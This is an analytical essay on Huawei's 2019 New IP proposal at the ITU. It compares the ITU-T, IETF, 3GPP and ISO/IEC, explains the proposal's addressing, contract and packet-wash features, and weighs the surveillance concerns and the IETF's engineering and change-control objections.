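# The New IP dispute at the ITU and its lessons for international AI standards

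## Technical standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how a product, process or test should work. Standards fix the dimensions of a shipping container, the shape of a plug and the order of the bits in a message between two computers. Most are voluntary, so a company can legally ignore them, but its product may then not work with anything else on the market. Many organizations write standards, some made up of governments and others of companies or individual engineers. Their subjects overlap, so the sponsor of a proposal can often choose where to submit it.

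In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei and several Chinese partners proposed a new internet protocol system, which became known as New IP, to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A different body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), developed the existing protocol. Its engineers, European operators and several governments opposed the plan, and it stalled. How can a state gain influence over a technical standard, and which of these routes failed in the case of New IP? Are the same routes open for international standards on AI safety, AI evaluation and the connection of AI models and agents, and do they give a state any real influence there?

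### How a voluntary text becomes binding

A law can make a voluntary standard mandatory without making the standard itself any stricter, as happened with the USB-C charging socket. An industry group published the connector's specification in 2014, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later adopted it as an international standard. Phone makers did not have to use it, and for years Apple kept its own connector on the iPhone. In 2022 the European Union passed a law that requires phones, tablets, cameras and some other devices to have a USB-C socket if they charge by cable, and the law cites the standard by number. Since 28 December 2024, manufacturers cannot lawfully put a phone on the EU market if its only charging socket is of another type.

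Procurement and contracts can also make a standard binding without legislation. A city buying tablets for its schools can require USB-C in the tender, which rules out bidders whose tablets use another socket. A car maker can write a standard into its contract with its dashboard supplier, which must then comply even if the law doesn't require it.

Trade law gives governments a reason to base their regulations on international standards. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds WTO members, distinguishes mandatory "technical regulations" from voluntary "standards". Article 2.4 requires a government that needs a technical regulation to use the relevant international standard as a basis if one exists or is nearly complete. The government need not do so if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its legitimate aim, for instance because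 of climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the international standard and serves one of the listed aims, such as safety or national security, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another government can still challenge the regulation but must rebut that presumption.

An international standard can therefore be valuable to its sponsor before anyone has to obey it, because WTO governments have a legal reason to base their own regulations on it. The agreement covers products and how they are made, but not services, and it leaves the specifications governments write for their own purchases to a separate agreement on procurement. It defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, without listing the bodies that qualify. A WTO committee has since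 added six principles, including transparency, openness and consensus, which ISO/IEC (2026) reproduce at the start of their rules for technical work. The ITU easily passes the membership test, but whether the IETF does is open to argument because it has no formal members.

### What the Internet Protocol does

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules for sending data from one network to another. A computer that sends a photograph first cuts it into packets, usually of no more than about 1,500 bytes each. Every packet begins with a header that contains the addresses of the sender and the destination. Machines called routers read the destination address and pass the packet on, one network at a time, without keeping track of the photograph as a whole. Packets can arrive out of order or go missing. Other protocols, which run on the sending and receiving computers, put the packets back in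 order and resend missing ones.

IP is also a common layer between many kinds of network, such as optical fibre, Wi-Fi, satellite links and mobile radio, and the applications that run over them, such as the web, email and video calls. Existing applications can run over a new kind of radio link as long as it carries IP packets, and the designer of a new application doesn't need to know which networks its packets will cross. Engineers often draw this arrangement as an hourglass, with applications at the top, networks at the bottom and IP at the narrow waist. IP is harder to change than the layers above and below it. The IETF first specified IPv6, a version with longer addresses, in 1995, but it still shares the internet with IPv4, which dates from 1981.

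### Four bodies compared

The ITU's standards-writing sector, the ITU-T, calls its standards Recommendations. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on information technology, and one of its subcommittees, SC 42, writes AI standards.

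| | ITU-T | IETF | 3GPP | ISO/IEC (joint committees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | 194 governments, and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations that join | Anyone, as an individual | Members of seven national or regional standards bodies, mostly companies | National standards bodies, with one delegation per country, and the experts they appoint |
| Who decides | Study groups of governments and other members; governments have the stronger say on texts with policy or regulatory implications | Working groups, whose chairs judge the result; a steering group then approves it | The member companies and organizations | National bodies, one vote per country |
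| By what rule | Consensus, through one of two approval processes | Rough consensus, without a vote | Consensus; failing that, 71% of votes cast | Consensus on the draft, then a ballot with two thresholds |
| Are drafts free to read? | Some; others are for members only | Yes | Mostly yes | Generally no; national bodies circulate them for comment |
| Are final texts free to read? | Mostly yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no; ISO and the IEC sell them |
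| Who must follow the result | No one, unless a law or contract requires it | No one, unless a law or contract requires it | No one directly; the seven bodies turn it into their own standards, and operators put it in contracts | No one, unless a law or contract requires it |

An assembly that meets every four years sets the ITU-T's topics, and study groups then produce Recommendations on them, according to the ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2025). The quicker of the two approval routes, the alternative approval process (AAP), is reserved for Recommendations without policy or regulatory implications (ITU, 2023). Under this process, according to the ITU's *About AAP*, a study group consents to a draft it considers mature, and governments and member organizations then have a "last call", normally of four weeks, to comment. If comments come in, the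 group's experts try to resolve them, and a further review of about three weeks or a decision at a study group meeting may follow. The group can also move a draft to the slower traditional process, in which the ITU formally consults governments before approval. Whether a draft counts as purely technical therefore affects how much say governments have over it, and this classification is disputed for a new internet protocol.

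Outsiders can follow only part of the ITU's work. Some drafts are on the open web, but its *Report from Adhoc on Resolution 1* (2024), a working paper on the ITU-T's own rules of procedure, was open only to people with a member's account.

The IETF has no member states or member companies. Its rules for working groups, which *Why standards exist, and who writes them* summarizes, provide for no formal membership, and people take part as individuals even when their employers pay for their time. Under the same rules, 51% does not amount to rough consensus, and without a list of eligible voters nobody could count a reliable majority anyway. The chair has to judge whether the group broadly agrees and whether it has dealt with the serious objections. This leaves some dissenters unsatisfied but makes it hard to win by bringing in more supporters.

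3GPP is a joint project, without legal personality, of seven standards bodies: two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. Under the working procedures of 3GPP (2026), a company enters by joining one of the seven, and 3GPP then calls it an "individual member". Every new piece of work needs the support of at least four individual members. If the members cannot reach consensus, the chair may call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast. A large corporate group can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries, so the rules cap its votes at 16 in any ballot, and at eight through any one of the seven bodies. According to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*, the voting software has applied these caps since February 2024. In a ballot of 100 votes, it takes 30 to block a proposal, so two groups voting at their caps could block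 it together, but one could not do so alone.

Voting in ISO and the IEC is by country. A proposal for a new standard needs the approval of two thirds of the participating committee members that vote, and four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must also commit experts. Those experts draft the standard in a personal capacity. The committee then comments on successive drafts until its chair decides that it has reached consensus. ISO/IEC and 3GPP define consensus in almost identical words, as general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whether opposition meets that description, and even sustained opposition does not amount to a veto.

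The draft then goes to a 12-week ballot open to all national bodies, including those outside the committee. ISO expects them to show it to as wide a range of interested parties at home as possible before they vote. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes of participating committee members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Suppose 30 committee members vote, 21 for and nine against, and no other country does. The draft meets the first threshold, with 70% in favour, but fails the second, with 30% against. If ten countries outside the committee also vote in favour, the share against drops to 22.5% and the draft passes. A draft that passes but still needs technical changes may go to a final six-week ballot with the same thresholds. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted, so a government that dislikes a draft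 on political grounds has to persuade its national body to find a technical objection.

Arguments over these bodies often distinguish multilateral decision-making, in which governments decide, from multistakeholder decision-making, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society decide together. The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to elect the organization's leaders and set its mandate (the subjects on which it may work), is strictly multilateral. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) describes how member states make the decisions and everyone else attends as an observer without a vote. The Internet Society is an interested party because it supports the IETF and, as a non-profit organization, opposes any extension of the ITU's mandate over the internet. It argues in favor of the IETF that anyone can join the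 work, and that anyone can read and implement the resulting protocols without membership or fees.

The two words fit the Plenipotentiary and the IETF better than they fit the bodies in between. The ITU-T belongs to an organization of governments but lets companies draft and comment. ISO and the IEC give each country one vote, but a private association may cast it. 3GPP gives its votes mainly to companies, so neither word fits it well.

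### The division of labour in mobile networks

These organizations compete over some subjects and depend on one another for others. For each generation of mobile technology, the ITU's radio sector, the ITU-R, first sets requirements for what a network must achieve and leaves open how to build it. The requirements for 5G included a peak download rate of 20 gigabits per second.

3GPP specifies how the technology works in enough detail that one company's phone can connect to another company's base station. Under 3GPP's procedures, its seven partner bodies convert the specifications into national or regional standards, if possible without changing the technical content. Members also submit the specifications to the ITU, which checks candidate technologies against its requirements and endorses the successful ones in a Recommendation.

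Both organizations rely on the IETF for the layer in the middle. 3GPP's scope of work expressly includes the use of "relevant Internet Protocols". A phone on a 5G network receives an IP address and exchanges IP packets like any other computer, and the machines that control the network's core communicate over HTTP, the web's protocol, which the IETF also maintains. The ITU takes part at the beginning and end of this process and leaves the detailed engineering of the protocols to others. Under New IP, the ITU itself would have designed a replacement for the layer that 3GPP takes from the IETF.

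## What the New IP proposal contained

The request reached the ITU in September 2019 as a "contribution", the ITU's word for a paper that members submit to a meeting. The paper, usually called by its number, C83, went to the advisory group that helps set the ITU-T's priorities. The ITU's record of *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019) lists four sponsors: Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Some later accounts, including one by the Internet Society, wrongly replace the ministry with CAICT, a research institute that belongs to it. The ministry's sponsorship makes it harder to describe New IP as one company's research project.

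According to ETNO, the association of European telecommunications operators, the sponsors wanted the advisory group to consider recommending to the ITU-T's next four-yearly assembly that the ITU-T take a leading role. Sharp (2020) quotes their aim as a "top-down design for the future network" in *An Analysis of the “New IP” Proposal to the ITU-T*, written for the Internet Society, which opposed the plan. The ITU restricts C83 to people with a member's account, so much of the public debate has relied on quotations like this one.

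Huawei explained the plan in a slide presentation at the same meeting, the *Tutorial on C83* (2019). In February 2020 it submitted *New IP potential standards in 2021* (2020) to one of the study groups, this time with China Mobile and China Telecom but without the ministry. None of these papers contained a finished protocol, and the sponsors were asking for permission to start planning. Mueller and Yoo reviewed the ITU documents and Huawei's research in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (2023) and found nothing that a manufacturer could have implemented.

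Most of the technical detail comes from conference papers, mainly *NEW IP Framework and Protocol for Future Applications* (2020), by Zhe Chen and colleagues, and *New IP: A Data Packet Framework to Evolve the Internet* (2020), by Richard Li, Kiran Makhijani and Lijun Dong. Any description of how New IP works therefore combines several documents, and Huawei changed its account of the project's scope over time.

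The predicted uses came largely from the Focus Group on Technologies for Network 2030, a temporary ITU body that studied what networks would have to do in 2030 and beyond. It began work in 2018 and finished in mid-2020. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names and allocates IP addresses, lists some of the uses the group envisaged: holographic calls, a "tactile internet" that transmits touch, "digital twins" (live computer models of physical objects) and connected factory machinery. Li, the chief scientist of Huawei's American research arm, chaired the group. Huawei then offered New IP as the way to meet the requirements his group was describing. In November 2019 Russ Housley, a former chair of the IETF, warned colleagues in an email, archived as *ITU-T SG13 / FG NET-2030*, that the group seemed to want to redesign IP and the protocols directly above it.

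Interest in a successor to IP extended beyond China. ETSI, the European standards institute, set up a group on next-generation protocols in December 2015. When the group wrote to the IETF about its work in 2016, it listed contacts at the American company Cisco and the British operator EE as well as at Huawei.

### The problems the sponsors described

In C83 the sponsors complained that engineers had designed today's network for "only two kinds of devices: telephones and computers". They said sensors, factory machines and satellites would increasingly use their own protocols, and the network could break into "islands". Huawei calls this collection of different networks ManyNets.

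This is weak as a general complaint, because IP exists to connect different kinds of networks. Sharp points to a 1977 demonstration that linked a radio network, a satellite network and a wired one, and to the more than 60,000 independently run networks in today's internet. Sharp adds that where islands do form, the causes are usually commercial or political. The Internet Society gives the example of the satellite operator Starlink, which uses its own routing system among its satellites while the rest of the internet treats the constellation as one more network.

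The complaint about address length has more merit. Chen and colleagues argued that industrial networks full of cheap devices need shorter addresses. An IPv6 address takes up 16 bytes and every packet carries two, so a battery-powered thermometer that reports a four-byte reading would send 32 bytes of addresses with it. An existing standard, 6LoWPAN, partly solves this problem by compressing IPv6 headers on low-power radio links.

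Huawei also wanted guaranteed limits on delay, which engineers call deterministic networking. IP offers only "best effort" delivery, so packets may arrive late or not at all. The IETF has tried to improve on this since the 1990s. Its Integrated Services scheme of 1994 let an application reserve capacity at every router on a path, but the routers had to keep a record of every reservation, which is impractical on a large network. Differentiated Services, from 1998, sorts packets into a few classes and gives some of them priority. It works on large networks but makes no guarantees for individual packets. Operators use it inside their own networks, but neither scheme has spread across the internet as a whole.

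The security complaint is that a sender can give a false source address, like a false return address on an envelope. Attackers do this to hide the origin of distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The problem is real, but Sharp doubts that a new protocol would fix it. Network equipment has been able to detect false addresses for years, but some operators have not switched the function on. Consumer networks have also hardly used IPsec, an encryption system included in the original IPv6 specification.

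The need for very high throughput, mainly for holographic calls, is the least convincing reason to replace IP. The speed limit that Huawei described comes from one version of TCP, the protocol that resends lost packets and slows down when the network is congested. The Internet Society replied that engineers can improve or replace TCP without changing IP. For example, QUIC, a newer protocol, already does TCP's job for much of the web.

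### Addresses, contracts and divisible packets

Huawei's solution was a new packet format. Its researchers based New IP on a Big Packet Protocol they had already worked on, in which a packet carries commands for routers as well as data. *SoK* (Wrana, Barradas and Asokan, 2024), a survey of six proposed redesigns of the internet, describes a New IP header with a compulsory "shipping" part, an optional "contract" and an optional "payload" description.

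The shipping part holds the addresses, which can be of different types and lengths. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the first eight bits of an address encode its size, structure and meaning. One value could introduce an ordinary IPv6 address and another a two-byte address that is valid only inside one factory. An address could also identify a video instead of a machine, and a router would then forward the request towards the nearest copy. Or it could identify a point on the earth's surface, which would help in a network of satellites that are always moving.

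A drawback of this flexibility is that if every router had to handle every kind of address, it would have to store and exchange much more routing information than it does now. Mueller and Yoo also ask who would manage and divide up a new worldwide address space, which the proposal does not specify.

The contract is the most original part. Each of its clauses is built from an event, a condition or an action. An event is something that happens at a router, such as a change in queue length. A condition is a logical test on that event. Actions come from a fixed list that all routers share. Wrana and colleagues discuss two of these actions. *BoundedLatency(t)* sets a time limit, after which routers discard the packet. *PktTrace* makes routers report the packet's path and the time it spent at each router. A contract can also request reserved capacity, so the sender does not need to exchange separate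 messages to reserve it. Huawei hoped the contract would combine the firm guarantees of Integrated Services with the scale of Differentiated Services.

The payload description lets a router drop part of a packet. Today, a router with no room for a packet discards all of it. *A Framework for Qualitative Communications Using Big Packet Protocol* (2019) introduced an alternative called "packet wash", in which the sender divides the contents into pieces and marks how important each one is. A congested router removes the least important pieces and forwards the rest. If the contents are a picture, it arrives blurrier but on time. But routers must be able to see where each piece begins and ends and how important it is, so the sender could not simply encrypt the contents as a single block.

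### One packet from a surgeon's console

Remote surgery is one of the proponents' standard examples. Suppose a surgeon controls a robotic arm in a hospital 1,000 km away. The console measures the position of the surgeon's hand, puts the measurement in a packet and sends it over optical fibre. The delay in one direction is roughly:

delay = distance ÷ signal speed + time to transmit the packet on each link + time in queues

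Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so covering the distance takes 5 milliseconds. A full 1,500-byte packet takes 12 microseconds to transmit on a one-gigabit-per-second link, so ten such links add 0.12 milliseconds. The time spent in queues is unpredictable. If 1,000 full-sized packets are waiting at one router, the surgeon's packet waits 12 milliseconds behind them, more than twice its travel time through the fibre. If the queue is full, the router drops the packet.

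Under today's IP, the header gives each router a destination address and perhaps a priority class, but no deadline. Priority makes a long wait less likely but does not rule it out. If the packet is lost, the console can send it again, which adds more delay. A hospital that needs better service can buy a private connection or reserved capacity from an operator, as banks and utilities have done for years.

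Under New IP, the console would write the robot's address in the shipping part and a limit of, say, 8 milliseconds in the contract. Routers along the path would reserve capacity when they received the request. Later packets would go ahead of ordinary traffic, waiting at most about 12 microseconds at each router for it to finish anything it was already sending. The total delay over ten routers would be a little more than 5.2 milliseconds. If a packet still missed its limit, a router would discard it, which suits surgery because the position of the surgeon's hand in a late packet is out of date. The video from the operating table could travel back in divisible packets, so that routers would drop the fine detail first.

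The arithmetic works only if routers refuse new reservations once their capacity runs out; otherwise the priority packets would queue behind one another. Every operator along the path would also have to honour contracts written by other operators' customers, agree on a price, and perhaps show competitors something of how its network runs. Mueller and Yoo, like Sharp, think such commercial obstacles did much to keep the IETF's earlier schemes from spreading, and a new header does not remove them.

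No protocol can deliver the one-millisecond worldwide delays that some proponents of New IP wanted. As the Internet Society notes, light travels only about 300 km in a millisecond, even in a vacuum. A surgeon operating remotely on a patient 6,000 km away would face a delay of at least 30 milliseconds each way through fibre.

Alain Durand, a technologist at ICANN, examined New IP in a technical paper in October 2020. According to ICANN's *Technical Content*, New IP could carry IPv4 or IPv6 addresses but would still be incompatible with existing equipment. Existing routers look for the destination address at a fixed place in the header, in bytes 17 to 20 for IPv4 and 25 to 40 for IPv6, so they could not interpret a header in which addresses vary in type and length. New IP would therefore have to run alongside the present internet, with gateways to translate between them, and any large deployment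 would probably take decades. That estimate is plausible given how slowly IPv6 has spread. The IETF raised a related objection about translation in its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020).

Durand also saw the guaranteed service as a partial return to the telephone era. His later slides, *New IP* (Durand, 2021), contrast IP's independent packets with virtual circuits, which a signalling protocol must set up before any data can move. Virtual-circuit networks competed with IP in the 1990s and lost, partly because they needed more expensive equipment. Huawei was betting that hardware had improved enough, and that remote surgery and automated factories would create enough demand, to make the idea commercially viable this time.

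### The charge of built-in state control

The *Financial Times* brought New IP to attention outside the industry in March 2020, when Anna Gross and Madhumita Murgia reported that it would include tracking features and a "shut up command" for blocking communications, and that it would "bake authoritarianism" into the foundations of the internet. Other journalists wrote of a kill switch. In the paper for ICANN, Durand criticized New IP on technical grounds, warning that it could make pervasive monitoring much easier.

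The charge holds only if New IP contains functions that identify people or cut them off, those functions add to what governments can already do with today's protocols, and a government that wants control needs them or would at least gain a good deal from them. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

Mueller and Yoo describe a March 2020 contribution in which Huawei proposed what it called "intrinsic security". A network operator would take an identifier tied to a subscriber's real identity, derive a value from it, encrypt that value and put the result in each packet's header. Routers in the sender's network would check that the source address was genuine and add an authentication code. Routers in the receiving network would check the code and discard any packet that failed. If a flood of properly authenticated packets still got through, the receiving network could use the "shut up command"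 to ask an "accountability agent" in the sender's network to cut off whoever was responsible.

Huawei presented the shut-off request as a defence against denial-of-service attacks, and the design included some privacy protection. Only the sender's operator would hold the key to the sender's encrypted identity, and the encrypted value would change with each flow of packets, so an outsider could not link all of one person's activity. But the documents leave open whether the operator could refuse a shut-off request or whether software would grant it automatically. A government could send such a request to silence a critic and call it a defence against an attack.

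The identifier would not be much use against serious attackers. They often work through machines they have taken over, so tracing the identifier would lead to another victim.

Wrana and colleagues see further dangers in the contract. It travels unencrypted because routers must read it, and the design does nothing to stop a router from changing it. A censor who controls routers could add a *PktTrace* action to a suspicious packet and receive reports on its route from routers abroad. The censor could also add a short time limit, which would disrupt Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through several relays. The relays make Tor slow, so its packets would repeatedly miss the deadline and be discarded under the same rule that usefully discards stale surgical commands. Wrana and colleagues infer these attacks from the published format, and the tracing attack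 works only if foreign routers obey a clause that the sender did not write. Still, Huawei could have guarded against tampering and apparently had not.

In a 2022 book chapter on New IP and human rights, Emily Taylor and colleagues object to the addresses as well. They argue that a lasting identifier for a person or a piece of content, visible to every router, would allow tracing on a new scale. Mueller and Yoo reply that Huawei proposed only a format with room for such identifiers, and that someone would still have to design and deploy them. New IP was also less unusual in this respect than its critics implied.

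Named Data Networking, a redesign that the US National Science Foundation helped fund, puts the name of the requested content in the header, where a censor can filter by it. Wrana and colleagues found opportunities for censorship in all six designs they studied. Putting more information in a packet's header lets routers do more for the packet, but it also gives censors more to act on, whoever wrote the specification.

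The claim that New IP would give governments something new is harder to defend. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing developed a very similar system for checking source addresses more than a decade before C83, and engineers put an improved version into service on a Chinese research network that runs on IPv6. In 2021 Huawei researchers published an architecture almost identical to "intrinsic security", but for IPv6. A *New York Times* article had already warned in 2006 that IPv6, which China had embraced, would make internet users easier to trace.

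The functions can run on existing protocols, where they could still do harm, so blocking New IP would not block them. A new international protocol might have spread them more widely, because manufacturers could have built them into equipment for every market, and a government would then only have had to switch them on.

Mueller and Yoo most strongly question whether a government needs New IP's features to control internet use, and they use China as their example. Since 1996 Chinese rules have forced international traffic through a small number of approved gateways run by state-owned companies. Internet providers and many websites need licences, which they can lose if they fail to remove prohibited content. Providers must check their subscribers' identities and record which IP address each one uses, and the police can consult a central database to find the right provider. An official who wants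 to cut someone off can order the provider to do it. New IP's encrypted identifier would save little work, since the police would still have to ask the provider to decrypt it.

Mueller and Yoo also argue that New IP would do little for other governments that wanted to copy China. An identifier in a packet is useless unless someone has recorded the subscriber's real name, and a filter on content addresses fails if users can reach the same content through an ordinary IP address.

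This argument is persuasive about China but less so about other countries. Many governments already require identification from anyone who buys a SIM card, so they have part of the system in place. Mueller and Yoo concede that China's controls are expensive and imperfect, and that its government is unlikely to be satisfied with them. Unlike an order to a domestic provider, the shut-off request crosses borders. A government can already block a foreign website for its own population, but it cannot have the site's connection cut at the source. Under New IP it could at least have requested this through a standard channel, though the effect would have depended on who could refuse, a question that remained unanswered.

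Huawei denied that it wanted to replace the internet's protocols or control its users. On a website he set up to answer critics, Li wrote that New IP "complements IP" and was for certain "business-critical industrial" uses. In July 2020 the company renamed its ITU proposals Future Vertical Communication Networks, "vertical" being a trade term for a single industry such as energy or manufacturing. A protocol used only inside factories would pose little threat to dissidents, but the 2019 tutorial had opened with a picture of TCP/IP and several other kinds of network converging into New IP. The Internet Society judged that the substance of the proposals had not changed. Mueller and Yoo allow that the retreat may have been a response to bad publicity, or a sign that Huawei could get what it most wanted from a smaller project.

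New IP received a partial defence from a competitor, SCION, another redesign of internet routing that Swiss banks have explored as a protection against attacks. In May 2020 Christelle Gloor of the SCION project wrote that "bashing" New IP without a closer look did not do it justice, and that Huawei had identified several valid problems. Her title, *Huawei proposes a 'New IP', but it is already here!*, shows the SCION team's own interest. The team had reason to agree that the internet needed a new architecture, but no reason to favour Huawei's.

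### Industrial policy as a motive

If New IP would have added little to China's existing controls, its sponsors may have wanted it for other reasons, which Mueller and Yoo find in Chinese industrial policy. In 2013 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for scientific infrastructure that included a large experimental network. It justified the network much as Huawei later justified New IP at the ITU, by saying that TCP/IP could not meet future needs for security, service quality and mobility. Huawei later tested features of New IP on the resulting network. In 2017 the State Council called for research on industrial networks, naming deterministic networking, compatibility between different kinds of identifier, and strong security guarantees, all of which appear in New IP. C83 also refers to "Internet+", the government's programme for bringing network technology into older industries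 such as manufacturing.

Huawei also had commercial reasons. Operators increasingly run network functions as software on cheap general-purpose computers, which reduces the profits of companies that sell specialized routers. New IP would have moved work from the computers at the edge of the network back into the routers at its centre. Li and his co-authors compared it to a courier service, which can charge more than the post office for speed and tracking. In 2021 they described network services under New IP as "customizable, trackable, assurable, and billable at the packet level". Customers who built their applications around such features would also have found it harder to change supplier. Geoff Huston, a veteran internet engineer, saw New IP as one of a long series of attempts by equipment makers and operators to avoid becoming commodity suppliers.

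It is less clear how far this displaces the darker explanation. Mueller and Yoo call an economic motive "equally plausible" in their abstract, but they go further in the body of the article, tracing nearly every part of New IP to some goal in China's development plans. Their evidence is a set of parallels between public documents, and China's plans are so broad that almost any network proposal would match some of them. The parallels on guaranteed delay are specific and hard to dismiss. The parallels explain the encrypted personal identifier less well, because factory robots have no legal names to record.

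Unlike New IP's other features, "intrinsic security" did not grow out of a large body of published research by the proposal's contributors, and Huawei left it out of several presentations it gave outside the ITU. It may have been a late addition, or Huawei may have expected it to appeal to the governments that vote at the ITU. No public document rules out the possibility that Huawei supported New IP because it wanted to sell routers, while a government ministry supported it because it wanted traceable traffic.

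## Who may change the Internet Protocol

To answer Huawei's request, the ITU's members had to decide whether the internet needed a new protocol system and whether the ITU-T was the right body to design one. They did not have to determine Huawei's motives first. A person could believe that IP had real gaps and still want the IETF to fill them, and some of New IP's opponents came close to that view.

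The advisory group first asked for opinions in September 2019, when it sent C83 and Huawei's tutorial to every ITU-T study group with a covering letter, the ITU-T's *LS/o on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019). The IETF also received the papers and replied on 30 March 2020. This was too late for the group's February meeting, so the IETF asked the ITU-T to consider its comments when preparing for the next assembly.

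The reply rests on four premises: engineers are already working on the problems, separate address systems need translators, protocol design should follow running implementations, and the IETF holds change control over IP. A premise that would still apply if the IETF's own engineers had written New IP is probably an engineering argument rather than a defence of territory.

### The engineering arguments

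The sponsors had presented small connected devices, satellites and guaranteed limits on delay as new challenges. The IETF answered that its engineers had worked on all of them for years. One of its groups on connected devices was just over ten years old, and billions of such devices were already online. The IETF had published a document on running TCP over satellite links in 1999. It also listed about ten projects on delay, from Integrated Services in the 1990s to Deterministic Networking, which reserves capacity for chosen traffic, and L4S, which keeps queues short. Video conferencing, gaming and augmented reality already ran over the internet, and the IETF expected further gradual improvements to be enough even for holograms.

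This objection would apply whoever had written New IP. It is nearly decisive on connected devices and satellites, because C83 had claimed that the network was designed only for telephones and computers. It is weaker on guaranteed delay, since a list of projects does not show that any of them will succeed. Sharp notes that the existing projects mostly concern networks controlled by a single operator, whereas Huawei wanted guarantees over long distances and across operators.

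The proponents argued in a draft for Study Group 13, the ITU-T group on future networks, that methods that work inside one building become much harder to use over a wide area, where signals take longer to arrive and many machines must keep their clocks in step. They also argued that today's addressing and routing suit fairly static networks and "cannot be improved through simple extensions" to handle drones, vehicles and satellites. The draft, which appears in the ITU-T's *LS on revised text of SG13 Questions* (2020), gives no measurements to support this. The IETF had not shown that its tools would provide long-distance guarantees, and Huawei had not shown that a new header would overcome the commercial obstacles between operators.

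In its argument about translators, the IETF identified a contradiction in the proposals. The sponsors wanted networks with different kinds of address to communicate, but they also complained that isolated networks with their own protocols need complex "translators" between them. Suppose a factory uses two-byte addresses and its supplier uses IPv6. Either both networks use a common layer, which IP provides now, or a machine at the boundary must keep a table of matching addresses and rewrite every packet. The table takes up memory, the rewriting takes time, and the connection fails if the machine does.

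This too is an engineering argument. The proponents replied that industrial networks had developed separately and already used incompatible protocols, so gateways to translate between them were unavoidable. They also considered the existing gateways too complex for very small sensors. That may be true of some factories, but it supports simpler gateways, or compressed headers such as those of 6LoWPAN, better than it supports a second worldwide protocol, which would itself need gateways to IP.

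The IETF also objected that C83 called for a top-down design for needs so far in the future that nobody could test it across the internet. The IETF had increasingly been writing standards and software in parallel, so that engineers could correct a design before it was final. While it was still drafting QUIC, HTTP/2 and the encryption protocol TLS 1.3, programmers wrote dozens of implementations and tested them across the internet.

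There is a sound engineering reason for this, but the IETF was also treating its own way of working as the general rule. Other bodies often start with requirements. Sharp even recommends the practice of 3GPP, which first identifies the services and requirements and then works with other standards bodies on the protocols. The sponsors could fairly reply that they were asking for permission to study, which does not require working software, but they would then be conceding that the work was still research. Study Group 16, which deals with multimedia, had already declined to begin work on delivering holograms, and Sharp quotes its explanation that they were at a "very early stage of research".

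### Change control

Change control is the right to decide what a specification says and how anyone may alter it. The IETF claimed this right over IP, along with copyright in the specifications. It asked the ITU-T to direct people to the IETF if they wanted to change or extend IETF technology, and not to accept their proposals until the IETF had discussed them. It offered to do the same for ITU-T technology. It pointed out that nobody had formally submitted anything like New IP to the IETF.

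This premise depends entirely on who is proposing the change, so it is a defence of territory. But there is an engineering reason for having the territory, which Bryant and Morrow (2009) explained in *Uncoordinated Protocol Development Considered Harmful*, written on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board, the committee that oversees the architecture of the IETF's protocols. A router can interpret a packet, which is only a string of bits, because a number called a code point identifies the packet's type. If two organizations give the same code point different meanings, the router cannot tell which meaning the sender intended.

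Some rules also have to hold everywhere. An IP packet carries a counter that each router reduces by one, and routers stop forwarding the packet when the counter runs out, so a packet caught in a loop eventually disappears. An organization that did not know the counter's purpose might reuse the space for something else, and looping packets could then circulate until they congested the network. Bryant and Morrow conclude that each protocol should have exactly one design authority.

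They admit that the IETF has also encroached on other standards bodies' work. In 1994 it specified how to send data over SONET, an optical system designed for telephone companies, and wrongly stated that the data needed no scrambling. Networks lost or misread data as a result. The IETF corrected the specification in 1999 with the help of experts from the ITU-T and the American standards institute ANSI.

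The argument for a single authority applies to changes to IP, but not obviously to a separate protocol with its own format and code points. The IETF admitted that it could not tell from the proposals whether Huawei meant to extend IP or replace it, and it invoked its procedures for extensions only in case Huawei meant to extend it. Change control gave the IETF no formal right to object to a replacement, so there it had to rely on its prediction that a replacement would create isolated networks and damage interoperability.

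The proponents objected to needing permission at all. The ITU-T's *Report of the sixth TSAG meeting* (2020) summarizes the advisory group's September debate, mostly without naming the speakers. One participant asked whether it was "appropriate or necessary" for the ITU-T to ask other standards bodies before starting new work. The proponents also cited resolutions in which the ITU-T's assembly had dealt with domain names, the allocation of IP addresses and the move to IPv6. These resolutions show that governments regard the internet as part of the ITU's business, but helping countries adopt IPv6 is very different from designing its successor.

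Study Group 13 had previously accepted a narrower role. In the ITU-T's *Response to IETF IAB liaison* (2009), it told the Internet Architecture Board that it had extensively revised a draft to recognise the IETF's responsibility for IP. It kept the right to set out what its members, including operators, required of a network, and asked the IETF how to meet those requirements. Much of C83 could have fitted this division of labour, but its central request that the ITU-T lead the design could not.

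### Opponents who were milder than the IETF

RIPE NCC was the first outside body to object. It distributes IP addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, and therefore has a stake in the present address system. RIPE NCC sent its *Response to "New IP, Shaping Future Network" proposal* (2020) to the advisory group's February meeting. The response criticized the design as bluntly as the IETF's letter did, calling it "unrealistic and unproven", and predicted that adoption would take decades. Yet RIPE NCC allowed that some of the issues "may warrant further study", as long as the IETF was in charge of any resulting work on IP.

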